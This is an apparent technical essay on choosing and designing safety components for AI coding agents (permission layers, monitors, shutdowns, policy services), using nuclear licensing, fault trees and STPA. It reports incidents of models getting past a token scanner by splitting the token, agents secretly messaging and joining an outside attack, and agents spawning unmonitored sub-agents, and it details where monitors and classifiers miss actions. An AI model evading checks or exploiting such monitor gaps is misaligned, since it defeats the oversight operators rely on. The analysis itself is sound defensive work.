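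In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had the program reassemble them as it ran. It wrote to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

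These incidents are strong evidence against trusting a fixed set of tests. They are weaker evidence against designating functions early, because a designer could have specified years before that the agent must not publish anything without permission or use credentials that nobody gave it. Those functions were right, but OpenAI learned that the sandbox and the scanner could not perform them against such a persistent model, so these components deserved less credit than they had been given.

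Some discoveries do add functions to the list. Lu and Bengio describe a series of OpenAI security tests in which agents in separate sessions found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. This practice grew into a network of about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but a team designing protections for a single agent could easily have left out the function of keeping its copies from communicating.

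The mixed-oxide plant is a poor guide here for two reasons. First, the NRC staff concluded that the applicant's accident scenarios were complete for the preliminary design, so the details left for later concerned protections against known hazards. An AI team, by contrast, has to defer part of the hazard list itself. Second, the plant could not release plutonium during construction, but a model can do harm as soon as someone runs it with tools. All of OpenAI's incidents happened during internal use or testing. The important decision for an AI system therefore comes before the first run with tools, well before public release.

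### Keeping the list open

The best reply to the objection is to designate functions early and state in advance what will reopen the list. DOE has a similar procedure for nuclear facilities, which determines whether a change is a major modification and must therefore meet the same design standard as a new facility. The coding-agent company could treat every new model as a major modification, along with any change to the prompt or the software around the model.

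The company can base another condition on its own logs. At 20 hazardous attempts a year, it expects fewer than two a month. If attempts occur independently, a threshold of six in one month would be reached by chance about once in eleven years. If the true rate were ten times higher, almost every month would reach it. If the rate were only three times higher, about four months in ten would, so the company should also track the total over several months. Real attempts tend to cluster because a single badly arranged project can provoke several. This would make false alarms more common, and each one would require a review.

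The company should also reopen the list, without needing statistics, if the agent does something harmful that no function covers. It should do the same if the agent gets around a component that the estimate relies on, even if no damage follows.

Such conditions work only if people act on them. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without authorisation in late May but did not understand its significance, and the tests ran until security monitoring set off a wider investigation on July 19. A condition such as "stop if separate sessions exchange any message" might have helped where "review any behaviour that seems significant" would not, because nobody would have had to judge how much the messages mattered. The company should also decide beforehand that write access closes until the review is finished. Otherwise the people who want the agent running will argue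 to keep access open before anyone has measured the risk.

OpenAI's repair gives some support for reopening a design in this way. The company built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access.

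The replay was an easy test because the safeguards came from the same incidents. The severity ratings also depend on the setting. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. On a company's live database server, the same command could cause an outage.

### What to designate for the coding agent, and when

The table applies this to the example at three points. The company rents its model, so before the model is trained, the company can influence the supplier only through its contract or its choice of supplier. A developer that trained its own coding agent could decide everything in the first row.

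| Point | Designate | Fix in the design basis | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The functions: no action of the agent may destroy customer records beyond recovery or leak them. The main systems: permission layer, monitor, separate backups. Readable reasoning, if the monitor will depend on it | The protections together fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The agent's key cannot delete records. No key within the agent's reach opens the backups | The demand rate, the monitor's model and its alarm threshold |
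| Before internal use | The separation between the agent's copy of the database and the live one. The block on outside connections. The log that counts hazardous attempts | The agent has no credentials for the live system. The conditions that will stop the trial | How many hazardous commands the monitor catches |
| Before release | The exact versions of the permission rules and the monitor. The prompt, if the demand rate depends on it. The emergency stop, if the risk estimate includes it | The permission layer fails on at most one demand in 100, and the monitor on one in 10. The conditions for reopening the list | How the agent behaves in rare situations |

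Most items in the first row require no knowledge of the model. For example, the company can keep its backups out of the agent's reach whether the agent turns out to be careful or reckless. The exception is readable reasoning, which the supplier can preserve or lose during training. If the supplier will not commit to preserving it, the company should plan for a monitor that uses only the agent's actions, and should rely on that monitor less.

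Internal use then provides some of the missing numbers. The copy should hold invented records, because real ones could still leak. Working at full pace, the agent would complete about 17,000 tasks on the copy in a month. The company would expect fewer than two hazardous attempts if its assumed rate is right and about 17 if the true rate is ten times higher, so a month is enough to expose a large error in the assumed rate. However, the company would learn almost nothing about how well the monitor works. If there are two hazardous commands, even a monitor that catches only half of all such commands has a one-in-four chance of catching both.

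The internal tasks also have to resemble the real ones. OpenAI concluded from its incidents that an evaluation should match the kind and length of the work a model will do after deployment. If the company's trial consists of ten-minute tasks and the deployed agent works through the night, the trial will miss whatever the agent does after hours of failed attempts.

By release, the company should have a list of individual parts, as the NRC expected in the mixed-oxide plant's licence application. Each part should trace back to a function in the first row, and any that doesn't may not belong on the list. If a function has no corresponding part, that is a reason not to open write access.

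### Safety cases that begin with design

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several AI developers have adopted the idea, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for the most capable models usually begin too late. In other industries, engineers start the case when development starts and keep it up until the system is retired. In the AI work that Feakins and colleagues examined, the case mostly justifies deploying a model that already exists. In their view, such a case amounts to the developer saying that it looked for problems and found none.

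They compare this with aviation, where engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. In their example, the argument that each hazard is controlled has separate branches for development, deployment and post-deployment. The development branch could cover the choice of training data, or whether to adopt an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

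The comparison with aircraft fits the system around a model better than the model itself, because nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from the choices made in training. Starting the safety case early is therefore most useful for the permission layer, the backups and the separation from the live system. The safety case for the model still depends mainly on tests and on experience in use.

Feakins and colleagues also warn against writing separate cases, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The staged list for the coding agent avoids this problem if the company keeps a single case and adds to it. For example, when the company gives the monitor credit before release, it should refer to the decision it made before training about readable reasoning.

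*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the safety case from the model to everything around it. Its structure links arguments about ethics, the wider system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Most of the coding agent's relied-on components fit naturally in the argument about the wider system, which covers backup systems, monitoring and human oversight. The paper proposes this structure and gives worked examples, but does not compare it with other methods.

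Habli and colleagues report that industries have adopted safety cases because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. British nuclear regulation adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil, railways and other industries followed after their own accidents. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that a safety case can become a mere paperwork exercise, as a review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

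## How to find the relied-on components in a preliminary design

The company has so far chosen its permission layer, monitor and backups by judgement, and a reviewer could ask how it knows that nothing is missing. The designers of the mixed-oxide plant had a procedure for identifying such components that works on a preliminary design and needs no failure records. It starts with an estimate of how bad each accident would be without safeguards.

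### Screening by consequence

The NRC's 2005 review of the plant describes the procedure, which comes down to seven steps.

1. **List the hazards.** The designers took natural and man-made hazards from a description of the site, and process hazards from the preliminary design. They recorded how much radioactive material each area would hold and checked each workshop against each type of hazard.
2. **Estimate the worst consequences with no protection.** For each type of accident in each area, they assumed that it involved the most material the area could hold, and they gave no credit to any safety system.
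3. **Drop the events below the threshold.** An event stayed on the list if it could give a worker more than 25 rem of radiation (250 millisieverts), or someone outside the controlled area more than 5 rem. Similar limits covered chemicals and the environment.
4. **Group the rest.** Events went into the same group if similar protections would deal with them. The one with the largest consequences is the group's bounding event, and protections that can handle it should handle the others. Leaving aside accidental nuclear chain reactions, the designers sorted 131 events into 54 groups.
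5. **Choose prevention or mitigation, and name the components.** For fires near plutonium canisters, the designers chose prevention, by limiting what could burn there. For fires in the sealed boxes where workers handle plutonium, they chose mitigation, with filters to clean the air and workers leaving the area.
6. **Set each component's design basis.**
7. **Recheck.** If the consequences are still too high with the protections in place, choose other components or change the design-basis values, and go round again.

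The designers dropped natural hazards expected less than once in a million years, but they treated every physically possible process accident as something that might happen during the plant's life. They could not exclude a process accident for being unlikely, so they needed no failure probabilities at this stage.

Which components the design relies on depends on the accident and on who is at risk. If corrosion breached a pipe that moves plutonium through the plant, the dose could exceed the threshold for workers inside but not for people outside. The designers therefore relied on maintenance and inspection to protect the workers, and named no component for the people outside. The ventilation filters would help in that accident, but only as defence in depth, whereas in a fire the plant relies on some of the same filters.

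The procedure also identifies equipment that nobody installed for safety. In the vessel where an electric current dissolves plutonium, an electrical fault could set titanium parts on fire, so the designers identified the vessel's insulators and guide sleeves. They also identified the air-conditioning in the emergency control room, because a chemical leak could disable the people who monitor the plant.

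### The coding agent's hazards

For the coding agent, the equivalent of "no protection" is that the agent makes the attempt with no permission layer, monitor, shutdown or backup in place. The company also assumes that the model's training and prompt provide no protection. It sets the threshold at any customer record permanently lost or exposed outside the company.

| Hazard | Worst outcome with no protection | Result |
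|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the customer tables | All records lost | Keep; bounding event for deletion |
| The agent deletes one customer's file | One record lost | Keep; same group |
| The agent overwrites every customer's address | All addresses wrong, perhaps unnoticed for weeks | Keep; bounding event for corruption |
| The agent sends an export to an outside address | All records exposed | Keep; bounding event for leaks |
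| The agent runs a query that slows the database | Some hours of poor service | Drop |
| The agent writes a report with the wrong totals | Staff redo the report | Drop |

The company needs separate groups for deletion and overwriting, even though both destroy records and deletion looks worse. A bounding event covers only the events that the same protections would stop. A key that cannot delete records does not prevent overwriting, and backups made after an unnoticed overwrite also contain the wrong addresses.

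The dropped hazards also need another review if circumstances change. A slow database is a nuisance for a car rental firm but could be dangerous for a hospital.

The recheck can change the design. Suppose the company first plans for the monitor to read commands as they run and for the shutdown to disconnect the agent within 30 seconds of a bad command. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so under this plan the database could be gone before the shutdown acted. On the second round, the company keeps the same components but changes their design basis so that each command waits two seconds before it reaches the database. During that delay, the monitor can read the command and the shutdown can disconnect the agent if the command is bad.

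### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Screening lists components for each hazard, and a fault tree then shows how their failures combine. The analyst starts from the harm and works backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. The main result is a list of minimal cut sets, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the harm. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

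The cut sets follow from the logic of the design alone, so an analyst can find them before any failure data exist, as PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a manual for fault-tree software, points out.

In the coding-agent example, harm follows an attempt if the permission layer fails and either the monitor or the shutdown fails. The monitor can only raise an alarm, and the shutdown has to act on it. Write A for a hazardous attempt, and P, M and S for failures of the permission layer, the monitor and the shutdown:

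harm = A and P and (M or S)

Multiplying out the bracket gives two minimal cut sets, {A, P, M} and {A, P, S}. The company must therefore designate the shutdown as well as the monitor, and its figure of one failure in 10 for the monitor has to cover the two together. Each set contains two failed protections, so the design seems to have no single point of failure once an attempt occurs.

Suppose the permission layer and the monitor both get their rules from a shared policy service, which records which databases are live and what the agent may do to each. The platform team built it so that nobody would have to maintain two copies of the rules. Then somebody registers the live database as a test copy. The permission layer allows a deletion because agents may delete test data. The monitor raises no alarm for the same reason, so nothing triggers the shutdown, even though it still works.

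Write V for a wrong answer from the policy service. The permission layer and the monitor can each fail through a fault of their own or through V:

harm = A and (P or V) and (M or V or S)

If V occurs, both brackets are true. The minimal cut sets are now {A, V}, {A, P, M} and {A, P, S}. A combination such as {A, P, V} also leads to harm, but it is not minimal because {A, V} is enough.

One wrong entry in the policy service therefore lets an attempt cause harm. The company must designate the service, even though nobody had called it a safety feature, and can no longer simply multiply the failure probabilities of the permission layer and the monitor. It could instead give the monitor its own list of live databases. This is easy while the design is still a sketch, but it helps only if somebody compiles the second list separately, because a script that copies the first list would also copy its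 wrong entries.

The first tree had the right logic for the parts it contained, but it was wrong because the analyst didn't ask what the permission layer and the monitor depend on. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from an electric-power research institute, recommends checking the tree by examining its cut sets for missing single points of failure, for symmetry where analysts would expect it, and for manual actions that back up automatic ones. The company's components share a network, a login system and a cloud account, so a tree with no single point of failure should have looked suspicious.

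### Asking how each control action could be unsafe

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the state of a system and its surroundings can lead to a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of STPA. First, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, showing people, teams and programs, the commands each can give, and the feedback each receives. Third, the analyst considers four ways each command, or control action, could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts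 for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

The table applies the third stage to one control action, the shutdown cutting the agent's connection.

| How the action could be unsafe | What could happen | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The monitor raises an alarm, but the message never reaches the shutdown | The shutdown also acts when it loses contact with the monitor |
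| It happens when it does harm | The shutdown interrupts a large update and leaves the records half changed | The database undoes any unfinished change |
| It happens too late | The monitor is still reading a long script when the two seconds run out | The permission layer refuses scripts too long to read in time |
| It does not last long enough | A scheduler restarts the agent a minute later, and the agent tries again | Only a named person can restart the agent after an alarm |

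In the second and fourth rows, every part does what its designers intended, including the scheduler, which is supposed to restart programs that stop. A fault tree built from component failures would probably contain neither case, yet together they add two items to the list, the database's ability to undo unfinished changes and the control over restarts.

The drawing also helps with components higher up, such as the policy service. In many companies, people control this service by editing a file in a code repository. If the coding agent can edit the same repository, it can change the rules that limit it, perhaps unintentionally when asked to tidy up old configuration files. The drawing shows this as an arrow from the agent back up to its own controls. The company should block the agent from editing the policy files, require a person to approve each change, and designate both measures.

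### What STPA has found in AI systems

Mylius tried the method on a published sketch of a safety case, for an AI company whose research agent might try to smuggle out confidential code. Monitors, a human auditor and a security team oversee the agent. Mylius drew up a list of 18 hazards, selected one for analysis, and followed four unsafe control actions back to possible causes:

- The security team detects an attempt but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist.
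- A bug leaves some of the agent's memory in place after a reset, and no check confirms that the memory is gone.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy. It can do so because its own text reaches the auditor, and because the same person may review its work again and again.
- The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and uses them to carry information past the memory resets.

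Only the second of these involves a broken part. The first matters most for the coding-agent company because it means the safety argument relies on the authority to order a shutdown. If an engineer has to ask a sales director before disconnecting the agent, the shutdown may come too late even if it works perfectly.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They also found that a shutdown command could come too late, either because the decision procedure is slow or because the warning waits in a queue. In the public descriptions they used, monitoring happens after a session ends, so the agent's code may already be in use when a warning arrives.

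Carlucci and colleagues identify a function that closely resembles the shared policy service. In their model, it sets the policies and permissions for everything else, including the developer's coding standards, the agent's limits, the review requirements and the monitor's alarm thresholds. They describe how these controls could loosen together over months without any single failure. Exceptions to the permissions pile up, staff remove alarm rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more and more code under unchanged rules. The same pressures weaken every control, so a problem that one of them would once have caught gets through them all.

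They also found that the published frameworks describe controls such as access rules, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but do not identify who writes the policies behind them. The companies may well have people who own these policies. For the coding agent, it is easy and worthwhile to ask early who owns the policy service, because without an owner nobody will notice when its entries go out of date.

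Both studies were done on paper, without examining a real deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues state that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and that the original safety case was not meant to be complete. The studies are good evidence that STPA produces plausible candidates, including organisational ones that a list of components would leave out. They cannot show how many of the candidates are real, or how many real hazards the analysts missed.

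The best practical result comes from outside AI safety. Mylius reports a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot took little effort for a company of Google's size, though the estimate of preventable incidents rests on hindsight.

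### The coding agent's list

Putting the results together gives the company the following list. The top grade is for components that the risk estimate depends on.

| Component | Why it is on the list | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Permission layer | Its failure is in both three-part cut sets | Top |
| Monitor | Its failure, with the permission layer's, lets an attempt through | Top |
| Shutdown | The monitor's alarm has no effect without it | Top |
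| Shared policy service | A wrong entry defeats the permission layer and the monitor together | Top |
| Human approval of policy changes, and the block on the agent editing them | The agent could otherwise change its own limits | Top |
| The database's ability to undo unfinished changes | The shutdown could otherwise damage records itself | Top |
| Control over restarts, and the authority to order a shutdown | The shutdown could otherwise come too late or not last | Top |
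| Separate backups | They limit the damage from deletion, but the estimate counts every attempt that gets through as harm | Middle |

The company would have written down the first three rows and the backups anyway. Its engineers would not normally call anything in the other four rows a protection.

The list of components to designate has grown, and because designation is burdensome, the company may want to shorten the list by changing the design. If the monitor used a separately compiled list of live databases, a wrong entry in the policy service could no longer cause a failure by itself. If the policy files were in a repository that the agent cannot reach, the company would not need a rule against editing them. Finding such changes is one of the main reasons to do the analysis while the design is still preliminary.

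### What analysts can still miss

All three methods start from a written list of harms. If nobody thinks of an agent publishing the company's source code, no tree will have that event at the top. The NRC staff addressed this problem by comparing the mixed-oxide plant's hazards with operating experience and hazard analyses from similar facilities. An AI team has less of this evidence, but it can at least check its list against public incidents, such as those Wang and colleagues collected.

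Unknown abilities are a harder problem. A fault tree can include the event "the agent gets past the scanner" without explaining how, and the company can then plan for it, but the analyst has to believe that the event is possible. Before OpenAI's model got past its scanner, an analyst might have assumed the scanner would fail only if it was switched off. It is safer to include an event in the tree for each protection being defeated, even when nobody can describe how that would happen.

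Fault trees also represent interactions between agents poorly. The company's tree covers one attempt by one agent. In the OpenAI security tests, separate sessions exchanged notes through a shared service that was working normally. For similar reasons, Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees. They argue that such methods trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

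STPA does better here, but only for the connections that the analyst draws. Mylius's scenario of an agent that hides information in ordinary files is close to what happened in the OpenAI tests, except that the agent in the scenario was passing notes to itself. An analyst could have found the version in the tests by drawing several agents around one shared service, but not by drawing a single agent. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would produce different drawings and identify different hazards from the same material. They used language models to suggest some of their scenarios and warn that this can skew which ones people consider.

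The company's rule is to reopen the list for every new model, and it should also reopen the control drawing and the fault tree. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitor may still be tuned to the old model.

### Why ranking has to wait

With a list this long, the company will want to know which components matter most. Engineers use numerical importance measures to compare how much each component affects the overall risk. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) covers these measures in its chapter on quantitative evaluation, after the data requirements, and covers cut sets in an earlier chapter on qualitative evaluation.

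The coding agent shows why the order matters. Write p, m, s and v for the probabilities of P, M, S and V when an attempt occurs. If all four are small and the failures are otherwise independent, then

probability of harm per attempt ≈ v + p × (m + s)

One measure of importance is how fast the risk rises as a component gets worse. For the permission layer, that rate is m + s, and for the monitor it is p. Under the company's plan, m + s is about 0.1 and p is 0.01, so the permission layer is about ten times as important. But if the permission layer turned out to fail on one attempt in five, p would be 0.2 and the monitor would be about twice as important as the permission layer. The fault tree is the same in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on numbers the company does not yet have.

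The policy service is even harder to classify, because it might account for nearly all of the remaining risk or almost none of it, depending on how often its entries are wrong.

Counting the members of each cut set gives a rough ranking without probability estimates. It is sensible to start with the smallest sets, but the larger ones still matter. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that several likely and nearly harmless events can combine into a serious accident, and that such combinations are often worse for safety than a single rare mishap.

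Estimating risk numerically too early can do harm. According to the same handbook, a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful Moon landing and return. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because, they reasoned, estimates from public information would only look quantitative. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history and monitoring records.

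The mixed-oxide plant's builder also took its time with risk ranking. NRC's *Meetings About Mixed Oxide Fuel* lists a May 16, 2012 discussion of a proposed risk ranking of the items relied on for safety, seven years after the NRC approved construction. Until the coding-agent company has its own figures, it can set priorities by consequence, since each item on its list traces to a particular loss. It should hold everything in the top grade to the same standard.

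## Monitors, permission layers and shutdown mechanisms

The permission layer, the monitor and the shutdown head the company's list. Each is a chain in which one part senses what the agent is doing, another decides whether to allow it, and another acts on the decision. The chain protects the database only if every link works, and works in time:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − (coverage × detection rate × chance of acting in time)

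Coverage is the share of hazardous actions that reach the component that judges them. The detection rate is the share of those actions that the component recognises as hazardous. A monitor can have a high detection rate and still provide little protection. If it recognises every hazardous action it examines but examines only one in four, it misses three quarters of them.

### Permission layers

A permission layer's safety function is to keep the agent's commands within what someone has authorised. The simplest version is a database credential without delete permission. The database checks each command against a fixed rule and rejects any deletion.

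Some developers now use a second language model to judge commands that a fixed rule cannot. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each command, and they approved 93% of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative that automatically allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that only decides whether to block an action. The classifier first makes a fast pass that leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons through the same material and may reverse the decision.

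In a test on 10,000 real commands, the second pass cut the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much worse result.

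| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in coding sessions | 11% | Anthropic |
| Attacks devised by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% | Anthropic |
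| 142 actions beyond what the user had authorised | 81% | BestHub |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This failure is systematic, and Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes it without unacceptable drawbacks.

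The stress test shows how coverage affects these figures. It varied how much each action would affect and how risky the setting was, and a Claude model graded the results, with human checks. The published counts imply that 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode's rules allowed them. The classifier blocked 27 of the other 91. Coverage was therefore 64% and the detection rate 30%, which multiply to an overall block rate of 19%. With the same coverage, even a perfect classifier would have left more than a third of the unauthorised actions unblocked.

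In Anthropic's own comparison, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. But the decline over a session fits Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about people who supervise automation.

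The same counts suggest that a person adds little as a second check behind the classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, rather than the 110 that did. A person who approves whole plans may do better, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single commands. For the coding-agent company, that favours asking an engineer to approve a batch of changes before it goes live, rather than each command in turn.

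A permission layer should refuse every command that writes or exports data when it cannot check a command because the classifier has timed out or the policy service is unreachable. Refusal is nearly always safe for a database because the refused command has not changed anything. The exception is a command that would have completed a change already under way, in which case the database must also be able to undo the unfinished change.

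When a permission layer refuses too often, users look for ways to switch it off. Auto mode limits the disruption from a wrong refusal by giving the agent the reason for the block and letting it try a safer approach.

### Monitors

A monitor's safety function is to detect a hazardous action that the permission layer has let through, early enough for something else to stop it. Some monitors examine a command before it runs, while others read the record afterwards, which is too late to prevent a fast harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the two types separately, as blocking interventions and asynchronous monitoring.

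OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents describes the second kind. A highly capable model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their commands and written reasoning. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees had noticed independently, plus others. This is a fairly weak test of the monitor's detection rate, because employees also miss cases, often the same ones the monitor misses.

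Anthropic's internal coverage was less even. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors sampled all traffic from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. At the 0.2% rate, a behavior that occurs 1,000 times has an 86% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but a single deletion has one chance in 500. A sampled monitor therefore provides useful evidence about how often agents misbehave, which is the company's demand rate, but deserves almost no credit for stopping any particular command.

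Reviewers' time also limits monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. These are good results for a cheap monitor. But they measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both overlook does not count as a miss. They also concern misuse by users rather than an agent's own mistakes.

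Even if the figures held for the coding agent, a 1% false-alarm rate on 200,000 tasks a year would produce about 2,000 false alarms, alongside at most 20 real ones. At most about one alarm in a hundred would therefore point to a hazardous attempt.

Developers deal with this by filtering the alarms again, which can also remove genuine ones. thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage of Anthropic's internal pipeline cut false alarms about 185-fold, but also discarded most of the genuine alarms in two of the cases Anthropic evaluated. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Auto mode's two passes likewise reduced false alarms but lost some genuine ones. A safety argument should use the detection rate measured after all filtering and human review.

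Monitors that block in advance have done well on a narrower task, stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though they raised costs and refused more harmless requests. The company should not assume its own monitor will do as well, because forbidden content is easier to define in advance than an unwanted database change.

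The most awkward way for a monitor to fail is silently, because a working monitor also raises no alarms when nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every second or so while it is running. If the heartbeat stops, the system should hold the agent's commands until the signal resumes. But a heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running. To check that the agent's commands still reach the monitor and that its alarms still reach the shutdown mechanism, the company has to periodically send a harmless imitation of a bad command through the whole chain.

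### Shutdown mechanisms

The safety function of a shutdown is to prevent the agent from changing anything after a trigger until a named person restarts it. The trigger may be an alarm, a lost heartbeat or a person with a button. The decision to shut down should be almost trivial by then, because deliberation delays the shutdown. Carrying it out is harder, because a program that the agent started can keep running with a valid key after the agent's session ends. The shutdown therefore has to close the connection to the database, cancel the agent's keys, end everything the agent has started, and prevent a scheduler from restarting the agent.

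Auto mode has a simple automatic stop. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. This limits an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier blocks. It does not protect against a single bad action that the classifier allows, because it counts only blocked actions.

Time to stop is measured from when the agent issues a command to when the command's effects cease. OpenAI planned to read alarms within 30 minutes, which is quick for a person but 200 times longer than the PocketOS deletion took. A human response can limit a leak that continues for hours or a slow corruption of records. For deletion, the company has to rely on the two-second wait built into its design and divide that time among the steps needed to stop the command. It might allow 0.1 seconds to deliver the command to the monitor, 1.5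 seconds for a decision and 0.3 seconds to close the connection, which leaves 0.1 seconds to spare.

If a shutdown mechanism fails, the agent should stop. Engineers can arrange this with a small gateway that keeps the agent connected only while it receives a fresh permission signal every second. A power cut, a network fault or a crashed monitor then disconnects the agent without anyone sending an order. The coding agent is an easy case because a company can do without it for an afternoon. An agent controlling a hospital's ventilation would need a safe fallback to take over, and that fallback would itself be a relied-on component.

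### Where a component ends

Applying the removal test to smaller parts gives a team a better boundary for "the monitor" than the model and its instructions, which may be all the team pictures. Anything a component cannot do its job without is part of that component, including people. For the coding agent's monitor, this includes several things that other teams probably own.

| Part | What happens if it fails |
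|---|---|
| Routing that sends each command to the monitor | The monitor examines nothing and raises no alarm |
| Configuration flag that exempts some traffic | The monitor works everywhere except where someone has set the flag |
| Credentials with which the monitor reads the commands | They expire, and the monitor sees an empty stream |
| Log of the monitor's verdicts | Nobody can distinguish an idle monitor from a quiet month |
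| Link from the alarm to the shutdown | The monitor detects the command, and the command runs anyway |
| Person who decides on a restart | The agent resumes before anyone has understood the alarm |

In practice, settings reduce coverage the most. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on. A company whose risk estimate relies on a permission layer therefore has to treat the settings file as part of that layer and control who can edit it.

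Old instructions can have the same effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee, whose AI use was outside the automated monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Instructions in a text file left over from earlier work led the agent to start further agents with permission checks off. These agents were also unmonitored, for a reason unrelated to the file, and people discovered them when one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

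Another organisation can also control part of a safety-critical component. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The isolation of that environment was a component that safety relied on, and it depended partly on a setting that Anthropic did not control.

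### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the clearest case of a boundary drawn too narrowly. The company uses classifiers to block help with making biological weapons, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

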